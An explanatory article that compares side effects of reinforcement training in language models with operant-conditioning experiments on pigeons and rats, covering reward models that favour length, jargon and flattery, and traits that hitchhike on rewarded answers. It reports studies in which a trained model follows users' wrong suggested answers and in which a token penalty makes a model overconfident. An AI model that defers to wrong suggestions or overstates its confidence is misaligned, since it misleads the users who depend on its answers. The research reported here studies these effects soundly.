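# Unintended Changes in Unrewarded Behaviour During Reinforcement Training

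## What counts as unrewarded behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a learner acts, receives a numerical score (the reward), and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. The reward usually measures one thing, such as whether a maths answer is right or whether a human reader would like the reply. But a reply also has a length, vocabulary, tone and degree of confidence, and often includes written reasoning before the answer. These features can change during training too, even when nobody intended them to.

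Unrewarded behaviour is any measurable feature of what the learner does that the reward does not depend on. A change in it is one kind of side effect, which is a change in anything other than the target behaviour, the behaviour that the designers want the reward to increase. Some side effects only appear to involve unrewarded behaviour, because the reward depended on the feature and nobody noticed. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of where the reward enters the training. Psychologists met a version of this problem decades earlier, when they fed a pigeon for one response and watched what happened to the rest of its behaviour.

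### How reward trains a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, which researchers call the policy and write as π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y the response.

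*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a loop. The program takes a prompt from a dataset, samples responses from the model, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make higher-scoring responses more likely. It then repeats these steps with the adjusted model. The batches can be small. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) used sixteen arithmetic questions per update, with eight responses per question, for a hundred updates.

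Because the model learns from its own samples, a response it never produces receives no reward. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing one particular film quotation, with no credit for near misses. One model produced it 3.5% of the time before training and almost always afterwards. Another never produced it in 10,000 samples, and its rate was still zero when training ended.

The simplest update rule is REINFORCE, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to an early paper on neural networks. In current notation it reads:

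Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change in them. The positive learning rate α sets the step size, r is the score of the sampled response, and b is a baseline, a typical score to compare r with. The last factor, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the log-probability of that response fastest. A small step based on this response alone therefore changes its log-probability in proportion to r − b.

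A common baseline is the average score of the other responses in the group. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) uses this baseline with groups of eight. Suppose three of eight responses to a maths problem are right and score 1, while the other five score 0. For a right response, the other seven average 2/7, so r − b is 5/7 and training raises the response's probability. For a wrong response, the other seven average 3/7, so r − b is −3/7 and training lowers its probability. If all eight are right, r − b is zero for every response and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

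The formula doesn't identify which part of the response earned the score. Some algorithms add a value network, a second model that estimates the expected reward partway through a response, and can then give different tokens different credit. Without one, as Lambert explains, every token receives the same r − b. If a correct response contains the word "perhaps", the update makes "perhaps" more likely at that point in the text, along with the digits of the answer.

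Training usually aims at more than a high average score. The standard objective also charges the model for moving away from where it started:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy π. The reference policy π₀ is normally the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over responses sampled from π. It equals zero when the two policies match. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages departures from π₀, and β sets its strength. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) already uses a reward of this form, with a single score at the end of each response. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

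The KL penalty slightly complicates the definition of unrewarded behaviour. It penalises any departure from π₀, whether in tone or arithmetic, so one could argue that every behaviour is scored to some extent. The definition therefore refers to r alone.

The score r can come from different sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model on those judgements, and the reward model scores responses during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and typically returns 1 or 0. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses and uses no reward. The important difference here is between the checking program and the reward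 model. Anyone can read the program to see what the score depends on, but a reward model is a large neural network, so researchers have to find out by experiment what its scores depend on.

### The same parts in an animal experiment

*Operant Conditioning* (Staddon and Cerutti, 2002) defines operant behaviour as behaviour "controlled" by its consequences. Operant conditioning is learning in which those consequences change how often an action recurs. B. F. Skinner described the standard arrangement in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (*American Scientist*, 1957). A hungry pigeon pecks a lit disc, and a tray of grain swings within reach for a few seconds. The peck is the response and the grain is the reinforcer, which makes pecking more frequent. When the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate falls again, which is called extinction. Food need not follow every peck, and the rule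 for which pecks produce it is the schedule. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first peck after a set time, such as ten minutes, produces food. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food follows a set number of pecks, such as 210. The time between one response and the next is the interresponse time. Roughly, a peck corresponds to a sampled reply, grain to a high score, and the schedule to the reward function.

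Research on animal learning also offers a distinction that helps define unrewarded behaviour. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) takes it from the psychologist Catania. A descriptive class consists of the responses that satisfy the rule for reinforcement, while a functional class consists of the responses that the rule generates. The two classes need not match, and side effects are one kind of mismatch.

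### One answer, four cases

Clay and colleagues trained a model on a competition problem that asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. In their simplest set-up, the score was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In a hypothetical case, a model reaches 117 after nine hundred words of working that include hedges such as "it seems likely" and "if this is right". After training, the model gets more problems right, and its answers are also longer and more hedged.

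Getting the problem right is the target behaviour. That it increased is no surprise and needs no special explanation.

The length and the hedging are harder to classify because they may have been rewarded. If a reward model had scored the response instead of the exact check, it might have given extra credit for nine hundred words whatever they contained. Length would then be accidentally rewarded behaviour, a feature that nobody meant to reward but that raises the score. The same can happen under an exact check, even though the check ignores the length of a finished answer, because longer working may catch more mistakes and so make the model right more often. Skinner pointed out a similar effect in animals. On an interval schedule, food becomes more likely the longer a pigeon waits, so a peck that follows a pause is especially likely to be rewarded, although the schedule does not require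 pausing.

Alternatively, the hedges may have had no effect on reward. Suppose the model's careful style of working produces both more hedges and fewer errors, and deleting every hedge would leave the scores unchanged. The hedges are then unrewarded behaviour, but they can still become more common because the update raises the probability of the whole rewarded response. Soubki and colleagues built a small artificial version of this situation. Their policy chose among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. A hidden quality determined each action's chance of reward, and the researchers attached to some actions a label that had no influence on reward. Training increased the label when it was more common among high-quality actions and reduced it when it was more common among low-quality ones.

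Finally, suppose someone asks the trained model how to sleep better, and it gives long, hedged advice. Training never rewarded answers to questions about sleep, so this is behaviour on unrewarded prompts. It raises a separate issue because the change appears outside the responses that training reinforced. Pigeons show something similar. Skinner reports experiments in which Norman Guttman and colleagues used food to reinforce pecking at a disc lit at one wavelength, then stopped the food and varied the colour. The birds pecked at colours for which they had never received food, though less often than at the original one.

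How far a change spreads to other prompts varies. Clay and colleagues trained an open model, OLMo 3, with random scores, so that no behaviour earned more than any other on average. After training on 100 maths prompts, its accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from about 65% to 62%. With 10,000 mixed prompts, performance collapsed on everything they measured. The second set of prompts was larger as well as broader, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth. The results do show that training can change behaviour when the reward carries no information about it, so a change that follows reward training was not necessarily caused by the reward.

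### Why apparent side effects so often turn out to be rewarded

A training update depends on the score actually given, though people tend to describe a reward by its intended purpose. The two differ most obviously in reward models, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured by how much in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, heavier in jargon, more flattering or set out as a list, while keeping the rest of the content unchanged as far as possible. They then had each result rewritten back towards the original, so that both versions they compared had been through rewriting. Across the reward models and the chatbots used as judges, the list won 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1%. Over all five features, the preferences went against the human majority in about 39% of comparisons.

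The rewriting matters because correlation can't show which feature affects the score. Long answers may score well because they are long or because they are thorough. Only changing one feature while holding the others fixed shows whether the score depends on it. For list format, the reward models were fairly close to the human judges, so a dependence on style is not always an error in the reward model, though it may still surprise people who thought they were rewarding helpfulness.

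Exact checks can also reward more than the right answer. Developers cap the number of tokens in a response, and a response that reaches the cap before it gets to 117 scores zero, so the check can favour brevity. Some developers add explicit terms to the reward, such as the length penalty that Clay and colleagues put into their quotation task to discourage rambling.

Soubki and colleagues also give a subtler example. They trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct choices. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. When they were right 25% or 10% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The researchers count this as hitchhiking, their word for a change in a trait that the reward does not explicitly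 target. But a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Copying suggestions that are right half the time is rewarded twice as often as guessing, while copying suggestions that are right a quarter of the time is rewarded no more often. Wrong suggestions therefore had a large effect only where copying was rewarded more often than guessing. On the definitions used here, following the suggestion looks like accidentally rewarded behaviour, unlike the inert label in the artificial policy.

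Their method could not have distinguished a trait that earns reward from one that only accompanies it, because it tracks how much a trait varies together with the growth in a response's probability. Its final estimates in the arithmetic experiment came within 0.033 of the measured changes, and it would be just as accurate for either kind of trait.

It matters which case applies, because each implies something different about learning and calls for a different repair. If a reward model rewards hedging, more hedging is the expected result of a badly specified reward, and it is no evidence that reinforcement spreads to behaviour the reward doesn't cover. The remedy is to correct the score. If the hedges merely accompany right answers, the score is already accurate. Developers could subtract a penalty for the unwanted trait, as Soubki and colleagues suggest, but that adds a new aim to the reward.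 If the hedging shows up in advice about sleep, the scores on maths problems may explain where it started but not how it got there. A single quirk can belong to more than one case. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' frequent use of creature words to a reward for a playful personality, but the words had also increased in replies to which that reward did not apply.

Acting on a partial diagnosis can make things worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence than its accuracy warranted. It answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its multiple-choice scores held steady. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had started,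 so the penalty was responsible. They argue that suppressing one feature redirects the training towards others that correlate with it. Part of the explanation may simply be that hedges take up tokens, so a penalty on tokens rewards the model for dropping them, whether or not the doubt was justified.

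## What do experiments on interresponse times show about unreinforced responses?

In an animal experiment, the experimenter sets the rule for delivering food and so knows what the food depends on. The experimenter also needs a feature that every response has and that a machine can measure. One such feature is the interresponse time (IRT), or wait, between one response and the next. A program can deliver food only for pecks that end a wait of one to two seconds, while recording waits of every length. If the waits outside that range change, then unrewarded behaviour has changed. The same design would work on a language model rewarded for replies of one particular length.

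Psychologists treat the wait between two responses as a property of the second response, so "reinforcing a wait" means reinforcing the response that ends it. *A Mathematical Model of Learning under Schedules of Interresponse Time Reinforcement* (Ambler, 1972) describes schedules that reinforce waits using a function u(t), the probability that food follows a response made t seconds after the previous one. In the example, u(t) is 1 between one and two seconds and 0 everywhere else. Many schedules that are not defined by waiting times also imply a u(t), which is how waits come to be reinforced by accident.

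### Why raw counts mislead

An animal can only wait six seconds if it has not responded in the first five. Long waits are therefore rarer than short ones even in an animal with no preference between them. Douglas Anger, the psychologist whose 1956 paper introduced the term "interresponse time", corrected for this with a measure called IRTs per opportunity. It divides the number of waits that ended in a band by the number that lasted at least until the band began. If R(t) is the share of all waits no longer than t, the value for the band from a to b is:

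IRTs per opportunity = [R(b) − R(a)] / [1 − R(a)]

The invented figures below show 200 waits before some change in training and 200 after it.

| Wait | Count before | Per opportunity before | Count after | Per opportunity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 100 | 100/200 = 0.50 | 150 | 150/200 = 0.75 |
| 2–4 s | 40 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 20 | 20/50 = 0.40 |
| 4–6 s | 24 | 24/60 = 0.40 | 12 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
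| 6–8 s | 18 | 18/36 = 0.50 | 9 | 9/18 = 0.50 |
| over 8 s | 18 | | 9 | |

After waiting six seconds, the animal was as likely to respond as it was straight after a response. Only 36 waits lasted that long, and half of them ended within the next two seconds. The first column of counts suggests a strong preference for responding quickly, with 100 waits in the shortest band and 18 in the band from six to eight seconds, but it doesn't account for how few waits reached six seconds.

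After the change, every count beyond two seconds has halved, but only the tendency to respond within two seconds has changed. Once two seconds have passed without a response, the animal behaves exactly as before. The bands' shares must add up to one, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere, even if the tendency to respond there is unchanged. Someone comparing only the counts would wrongly conclude that training had suppressed the four later bands.

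The natural comparison is with an animal that responds at random, with the same chance at every moment. Its waits follow an exponential distribution, with density λe^(−λt), where 1/λ is the average wait. If the average is four seconds, about 79, 48, 29 and 18 of 200 waits fall in the first four bands of the table. The counts drop steeply, but the figure per opportunity is 0.39 in every band. If that figure varies between bands, the chance of responding depends on the time since the last response.

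### Moving food from one wait to another

Anger asked whether ordinary schedules shape waiting times that nobody set out to reinforce. On a variable-interval schedule, food becomes available after unpredictable periods with a fixed average, and the next response collects it. Like the interval schedules Skinner described, it makes food more likely after longer waits but doesn't require them. Norman (1966), in *An Approach to Free-Responding on Schedules that Prescribe Reinforcement Probability*, shows that if food becomes available at random moments, the probability that a response after a wait of t produces food is u(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the average period. With an average of four minutes, a response after two seconds has a 0.8% chance of producing food, and a response after twenty seconds has an 8% chance. Responses after short waits may still produce more food per hour, because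 there are so many of them.

In *The Effect upon Simple Animal Behavior of Different Frequencies of Reinforcement*, a reprint of a 1954 report, Anger (1973) tested whether the food earned by waits of different lengths between lever presses affected how likely those waits were. Rats pressed a lever on a four-minute schedule for more than 35 days, until their behaviour was stable. Waits of under four seconds had a high probability per opportunity and earned the most food per hour. The apparatus then set the hourly food for each four-second band separately, matching the values from the ordinary schedule, and the waits hardly changed. Next, Anger moved 3.3 reinforcers an hour from the shortest band to another. The probability of the shortest waits fell, then rose again when Anger moved the food back.

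A four-minute schedule offers about fifteen reinforcers an hour, so moving roughly a fifth of them was enough to have an effect. The experiment is good evidence that accidental reinforcement of particular waits affects how often they occur. It doesn't test waits that never produced food, because the shortest waits still produced some.

Anger also made the stronger claim that the curve of IRTs per opportunity comes to agree with the curve of reinforcements per hour. Ambler proved that the agreement can't be exact, even if one curve is rescaled to fit the other. Every wait ends eventually, so the sum of the chances of responding grows without limit as longer waits are included, while the total food earned across all waits is finite. The proof rules out an exact law but does not contradict Anger's experimental result. Looking back, Anger (1984) conceded that researchers had found only a rough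 relation and that other theories had taken over.

Later experiments gave tighter control over which interresponse times were reinforced. Shimp (1973), in *Synthetic Variable-Interval Schedules of Reinforcement*, assigned each reinforcer at random to one of ten narrow bands of interresponse times and varied each band's share. Between one and six seconds, the three pigeons generally produced a wait more often when it received a larger share of the food. Between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds, the control was weak and followed no simple rule. Davison, in *Interresponse times and the structure of choice*, reanalysed data from birds choosing between two schedules and similarly found that waits of about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds were the least sensitive to reinforcement. Very quick repeats may depend more on how a pigeon moves than on past reinforcement.

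Waits that were reinforced equally often didn't occur equally often either. When Shimp's ten bands earned food equally often, the frequency of each wait was roughly proportional to one divided by its length, so a 1.5-second wait was about four times as common as a six-second one. Shimp's earlier paper, *The concurrent reinforcement of two interresponse times*, had reported a matching rule for two waits, by which reinforced two-second waits should be three times as common as reinforced six-second waits. Frequent short waits therefore don't show that the schedule favours them.

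Wilkie and Pear (1972), in *Intermittent Reinforcement of an Interresponse Time*, ran almost exactly the experiment described at the start. Rats could earn food only by pressing a lever after waiting 1.0 to 2.0 seconds, and the researchers varied the schedule on which these waits earned food. The rate of these waits and their pattern over time changed with the schedule, much as those of lever presses do. Wilkie and Pear concluded that a waiting time behaves like any other operant. This finding concerns only the reinforced range and does not show what happened to waits outside it, such as those of half a second or three seconds.

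Shimp's *Magnitude and frequency of reinforcement and frequencies of interresponse times* shows more clearly what happens to unreinforced waits close to the reinforced ones. Pigeons could earn grain by waiting 1.5 to 2.5 seconds or 3.5 to 4.5 seconds between pecks, with lights marking each period. Their waits fell into two groups, one from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds and one from 3.0 to 4.5 seconds. Each group included unreinforced waits that were up to half a second too short, but none that were too long. This makes sense because a bird aiming for the reinforced period will sometimes peck too early, but to peck too late it must first wait through a full second in which a light is on and a peck could earn grain.

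In all these experiments, an animal that changes its waits usually also changes how often it eats, so the effects of the two are hard to tell apart. Kuch and Platt, in *Reinforcement rate and interresponse time differentiation*, separated them with a percentile schedule, which judges each wait against the animal's own recent waits. This lets the experimenter hold the rate of food steady as behaviour shifts. With no selection by waiting time, more frequent food shortened the average wait slightly. Selecting long waits changed the average a great deal at the same rate of food, and the two effects did not interact. More food therefore does speed up responding in general, but too little to explain most of the effect of selective reinforcement.

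### Bursts that earn nothing

On a schedule of differential reinforcement of low rates (DRL), food follows a response only if a minimum time has passed since the previous one. On DRL 20 seconds, a peck after 19 seconds produces no food and restarts the 20-second wait. Animals slow down on these schedules. Anger recalls finding in 1948 that reinforcing long waits slowed rats even when slowing brought them more food, and more food would ordinarily speed them up.

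They do not slow down uniformly, however. As Ambler draws it, the typical record of interresponse times has one peak near the required wait and another close to zero. The peak near zero is missing in some experiments but hard to get rid of in animals. In *Seasonal influences on sleep and executive function in the migratory White-crowned Sparrow*, birds on DRL 20 seconds still showed both peaks, one in the shortest two-second band and one among the waits long enough for food. The quick second pecks persisted even though they never produce food on this schedule and also postpone it.

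Ambler reviews several explanations for the short waits. R. W. Malott and W. W. Cumming suggested that they reflect a general tendency for reinforcement to produce more responding, separate from learning when to respond. J. R. Millenson proposed that short waits are easier to reinforce. Ambler found no clear support for this in Shimp, *The reinforcement of short interresponse times*, which reinforced five different short waits in turn. Murray Sidman noticed that bursts often came straight after a near miss, a wait only slightly too short, and that a successful wait often followed. Perhaps the burst resets an internal clock, but Ambler points out that the same sequence would appear if the near miss had failed to reset the clock, so that it went on reading "time to respond".

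If Malott and Cumming are right, giving food for a long wait directly causes more short ones. On Sidman's account, the burst comes from missing food, and reinforcing the long wait matters only because it creates the chance to miss. Some recent evidence suggests that bursts and timed waits are at least partly separate. *Ethanol Reinforcement Elicits Novel Response Inhibition Behavior in a Rat Model* compared rats with and without a history of ethanol exposure on DRL 15 seconds, with ethanol as the reinforcer. When the researchers fitted a mathematical model to the waits, the groups differed only in how quickly the bursts died away.

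Norman built the general tendency into a model of learning. After food for a wait of length t, the distribution of waits I changes to:

new I = (1 − θ) · I + θ · [(1 − α) · F + α · L(t)]

F is a distribution concentrated on very short waits, and L(t) is a distribution centred on t. The constant θ sets how much a single reinforcer changes the distribution of waits, and α sets how much of that change goes to waits like the reinforced one. A response without food moves the distribution towards long waits. Norman also suggested letting the spread of L(t) grow in proportion to t, so that food for a ten-second wait would affect a range twice as wide as food for a five-second wait.

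Suppose, for illustration, that θ is 0.1, α is 0.2, 60% of the waits in F are below one second, and food follows a seven-second wait. If 20% of waits were under a second, their share rises to 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 22.8%. If 5% were between six and eight seconds, and L(7) lies wholly inside that band, their share rises to 6.5%. A share of 10% between three and four seconds falls to about 9%. In this example, a single reinforcer increases the share of waits near seven seconds and the share of very short waits, which least resemble the reinforced one, while reducing the share in between.

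Norman tested the idea on a pigeon that received food 40% of the time for waits of at least six seconds and never for shorter ones. The distribution of the 502 recorded waits had two peaks, as the model predicted. But Norman chose the model's constants by trial and error to suit this one bird, so the match shows only that the assumption can produce the pattern. Preliminary training commonly reinforces every peck, however short the wait before it, so the bird's bursts may be part of a habit that food helped establish, even though they never earn food on the DRL schedule.

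### Resemblance to the reinforced wait, or closeness to the food?

Waits just short of a reinforced band look like response induction, an increase in unreinforced responses that resemble the reinforced one. For example, a bird that has learned to wait two seconds will sometimes wait only 1.4 seconds. Norman's L(t) expresses the same idea. Induction can't explain the bursts, though, because half-second waits are among the least similar to a twenty-second wait.

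According to the rival explanation, food that follows a series of responses may strengthen the last peck most and the pecks of the previous few seconds less, because the food reaches them after a delay. Catania (1971), in *Reinforcement schedules*, required pigeons to complete a set number of pecks, either all on one key or in a fixed sequence on two. The two-key rule moved some pecks from one key to the other without changing the total. This would be expected if the food also strengthened the earlier pecks in the sequence.

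Richardson (1976), in *The sensitivity of the pigeon's keypeck to the differential reinforcement*, used this idea to explain DRL schedules without any selection of waiting times. For half of each session, a pigeon worked on a DRL schedule that required a minimum wait, which ranged from half a second to five minutes across conditions. For the other half, under a different coloured light, it worked on a yoked variable-interval schedule, which had no minimum wait but whose intervals copied the times between reinforcers in the DRL half.

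The birds always pecked faster in the half with no required wait. About 85% of all pecks fell there for every required wait from three seconds to five minutes. Richardson argued that birds sensitive to the length of their waits should have responded differently to such different requirements. The alternative explanation is that a DRL schedule guarantees a period without pecks before each reinforced peck. The delayed food strengthens whatever the bird does in that period, such as moving about, and this behaviour competes with pecking. On the variable-interval schedule, the bird can peck during those same few seconds, and the food strengthens those pecks instead.

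At the half-second requirement, two birds earned food for every peck they made in the DRL half, so reinforcement wasn't selecting for particular interresponse times. They still pecked faster in the other half. Richardson attributes this to rapid unrewarded pecking during the longer gaps between reinforcers. The result shows that a difference between yoked halves needn't come from the required wait.

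The constant 85% is hard to interpret because it is a ratio of overall rates, and two quite different distributions of waits between pecks can have the same overall rate. In a second experiment, with four new birds and a 180-second requirement, the fast pecking stayed within the variable-interval half. But the changes in speed didn't coincide with the change of light, so the birds' behaviour was only loosely tied to the rule in force.

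Kuch and Platt held the rate of food constant, but their result doesn't establish selection by waiting time as the explanation. Reinforcing only long waits always leaves a gap without responses before the food, so selection by waiting time and delayed reinforcement both predict slower responding. Delayed reinforcement can explain how fast an animal responds, but not why its waits cluster just past twenty seconds. To produce that cluster, the animal must either time its waits or fill them with some other activity that happens to last about long enough.

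Comparing ratio with interval schedules gives some idea of how much each process contributes. On a variable-ratio schedule, food follows an unpredictable number of responses. In the purest version, every response has the same chance of food, so u(t) is flat. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* subtracted the average of all waits from the average of the rewarded ones. The difference was 3.3 seconds on an interval schedule and about −15 seconds on a ratio schedule with a similar rate of reward. Animals usually respond faster on ratio schedules, and the lack of extra reward for waiting is one possible reason.

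Selection by waiting time explains only part of the difference in response rate between ratio and interval schedules. In *Response-rate differences in variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules*, Cole started with a ratio schedule and replaced it with interval schedules that copied parts of it. Responding was slow when these matched only the intervals between reinforcers. When they also matched which waits between responses earned food, the rate was higher but still below that on the ratio schedule.

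Bowers, Hill and Palya (2008) found that pigeons on variable-ratio schedules generally produced a distinct group of short waits between pecks and a broad spread of longer ones, while variable-interval schedules gave a more continuous spread. The distinct short group also appeared on an interval schedule modified so that faster pecking made food more frequent. The overall connection between pecking faster and getting more food may therefore matter, even if no particular wait has a better chance of food. Kintsch's *Frequency Distribution of Interresponse Times During VI and VR Reinforcement* (1965) reportedly found that the two kinds of schedule gave similar distributions once the animal had made its first response after food, so the contrast may depend on which waits the analysis includes.

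### Responses that come in bouts

Everything so far has treated each wait as a separate choice. Many animals instead respond in bouts, several quick presses followed by a pause. *Simulating bout-and-pause patterns with reinforcement learning* lists the same pattern in people's letters and emails, cows' foraging and the walking of fruit flies. Brackney, Cheung and colleagues (2011), in *The Isolation of Motivational, Motoric, and Schedule Effects on Operant Performance*, describe it with two exponential distributions in place of one:

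p(t) = (1 − q) · w · e^(−wt) + q · b · e^(−bt)

After each press, the rat leaves the lever with probability q. If it stays, it presses again at the fast rate w, and if it leaves, it comes back at the slow rate b. When q is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to that of the random responder. Researchers check for bouts by plotting the share of waits longer than t on a logarithmic scale. Random responding produces a straight line, while bouts produce a line that is steep at first and then shallow, which *Bouts, Pauses, and Units of Operant Performance* calls a "broken stick".

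The model changes how to interpret a change in a band of waits. If 80% of waits fall within bouts and average one second, while the other 20% separate bouts and average twenty, a rat presses 12.5 times a minute. If greater hunger then brings it back to the lever after ten seconds on average, the rate rises to about 21 presses a minute, and waits longer than twenty seconds fall from 7% of the total to under 3%. The share below one second hardly changes. The rat's pace within bouts is the same as before, although someone looking only at the overall rate would say that it presses faster.

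Brackney and colleagues gave six rats two levers, one higher and stiffer than the other, and varied the schedule and the rats' hunger. A day without food raised only the rate at which the rats began bouts of pressing. The stiffer lever lengthened the minimum time between presses and made the rats begin bouts less often, but it did not significantly change the overall rate of pressing. When food required five presses after the interval ran out instead of one, bouts became longer and denser, but the rats began them less often.

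In that last result, the denser bouts are accidentally rewarded behaviour because five quick presses bring food sooner than five slow ones, whereas the longer pauses are more likely to be a side effect because starting fewer bouts doesn't bring food sooner. Shull and Grimes (2003), in *Bouts of responding from variable-interval reinforcement of lever pressing by rats*, also found that an added ratio requirement raised the total rate of pressing, but the total rate alone doesn't show whether bouts became denser while pauses grew longer.

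Bouts also suggest another possible explanation for the bursts on DRL schedules. If a rat's unit of behaviour is a run of presses, then food for the first press may strengthen the whole run, including the quick presses that follow. On this view, the experimenter's bands of interresponse times divide what the rat learned as a single unit.

### Did the unreinforced waits actually rise?

Induction probably explains the waits just below each reinforced band in Shimp's two groups, because the birds had no other evident reason to concentrate unreinforced pecks in the half second before the band opened. On DRL schedules, waits between the burst and the required time become relatively scarce, partly because waits that end in a burst never get that far. Only figures per opportunity can show whether the birds also became less inclined to respond in that interval.

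Results for the shortest waits were the least consistent. Richardson recorded the same eight pigeons on DRL 10 seconds before and after adding the variable-interval half-session, in which most waits were under two seconds. If fast pecking had spread from the variable-interval half to the DRL half, short waits should have become more common in the DRL half. They became more common in two birds, stayed about the same in three, and became less common in three.

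The amount of unreinforced responding can also depend on an animal's earlier training. Richardson raised the required wait for some birds from ten seconds to two minutes, then lowered it again. In three of four comparisons, the birds pecked faster in the DRL half on the way down than they had at the same requirement on the way up. *The Effect of Changes in Criterion Value on Differential Reinforcement* (Pizzo, Kirkpatrick and Blundell, 2009) also examined changes in the required wait, which have practical importance because researchers use DRL schedules to measure impulsivity and the effects of drugs.

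Most of these studies describe the settled behaviour of a few animals that had already learned to peck or press for food. They show much more clearly which unreinforced waits occur under a given rule than which ones the rule increased. An unreinforced wait can be common because it resembles a reinforced one, because food arrived soon after it, because it is part of a bout of responses, or because it remains from earlier training. A histogram of settled behaviour looks much the same in each case.

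## What else changes when an animal is reinforced for one response?

An experiment on waiting times records only the rat's lever presses, but between presses the rat also grooms, sniffs, drinks and rears against the wall. Diaz, Bruner and Flores point out in *La Resurgencia de Conducta Inducida* (2019) that most conditioning experiments never record such behaviour, so changes in it go unnoticed. Researchers who did record it found that some of it increases when food follows another response and some of it decreases. Several processes cause these changes, and they can have opposite effects on the same behaviour.

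### Levers that never produce food

Escobar and Bruner (2007), in *Response Induction During the Acquisition and Maintenance of Lever Pressing with Delayed Reinforcement*, gave rats a row of seven identical levers. Only the middle one produced food, and the delay between press and food differed between groups. A thesis with the same design, Escobar Hernández (2001), *Adquisición e inducción de palanqueo en ratas bajo reforzamiento demorado*, describes what happened on each lever. Twenty-one rats untrained in lever pressing spent 50 sessions in the chamber. After an unpredictable period, a press on the middle lever started a delay of 0 to 32 seconds before a pellet arrived. The period and the delay together averaged 32 seconds in every group, so a longer delay did not in itself make food scarcer.

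With no delay, almost all presses were on the middle lever. As the delay grew, the middle lever's share of presses fell, and at 32 seconds all seven levers had similar shares. In general, the further a lever was from the middle, the smaller its share, and distance accounted for about two thirds of the variation.

Shares can be misleading here, as they are with waiting times. As the delay grew, pressing on the middle lever declined steadily, while the number of presses per pellet on the other levers stayed roughly constant. The rate of pressing on most of those other levers was close to zero with no delay, higher at four and eight seconds, and close to zero again at 32 seconds. Presses were therefore evenly spread at the longest delay mainly because pressing on the middle lever had fallen. The evidence that unreinforced pressing increased comes from the intermediate delays.

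Researchers mainly disagree about whether these presses generalised from the working lever or were reinforced by accident, since a rat can press a neighbouring lever during a delay just before the pellet drops. Sutphin, Byrne and Poling, whose experiment Escobar Hernández reviews, favoured accidental reinforcement. Their rats pressed a second, useless lever more often when food came later, and hardly pressed it when doing so cancelled the next pellet. But that penalty would suppress the presses whatever their cause. Their procedure also restarted the delay after each further press on the working lever, which gave the rats a reason to leave it. Keely, Feola and Lattal (2007), in *Contingency Tracking During Unsignaled Delayed Reinforcement*, used a similar restarting delay and attributed presses on the useless lever to a mixture of past training, closeness to food and generalisation from the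 working lever.

Diaz and colleagues removed the programmed delay. When presses on the middle lever produced food at unpredictable times, about 15 seconds apart on average, four rats also pressed the other six levers more, with smaller increases on levers farther from the middle. This makes accidental reinforcement a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a rat can press another lever and then quickly press the middle one. Some presses may also be unrelated to food. Cabrera (2013), in *An affordance analysis of unconditioned lever pressing in rats and hamsters*, notes that rats exploring a chamber often stand up and lean on the wall, and that they can also lean on a firm lever at the right height.

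But exploration can't be the whole explanation. When Diaz and colleagues stopped rewarding presses on the middle lever with food and rewarded chain pulls instead, presses on all seven levers fell. When they then stopped giving food altogether, the presses came back at a low rate, and in the first two sessions all four rats spread them across the levers much as before. The unreinforced presses seem to have been part of what the rats learned.

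*Sample records for active lever responding* includes an abstract describing experiments on an increase in lever pressing that its authors call induction. Unreinforced presses on an adjacent lever also increased, but wheel running and nose poking did not, so food does not simply make animals more active.

### Thorndike's "spread of effect"

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, thought that rewarding a right answer could also strengthen wrong answers given shortly before or after it. In an experiment described in *After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999), people heard a long list of words and guessed a number from one to ten for each. The experimenter said "right" after an arbitrary guess and "wrong" after those around it. When people went through the list again, they repeated wrong guesses more often the closer those guesses had been to the "right" one, in either direction. Thorndike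 considered this the most important finding of his career, because there is no logical reason to repeat one wrong answer more than another.

Critics replied that people don't guess numbers independently. Suppose someone tends to say 3 after 7. On the first run, the person says 7 to the fifth word and is told "right", then says 3 to the sixth and is told "wrong". On the second run, the person repeats the 7 because it was right, then says 3 out of habit, even though nothing has strengthened the connection between the sixth word and 3.

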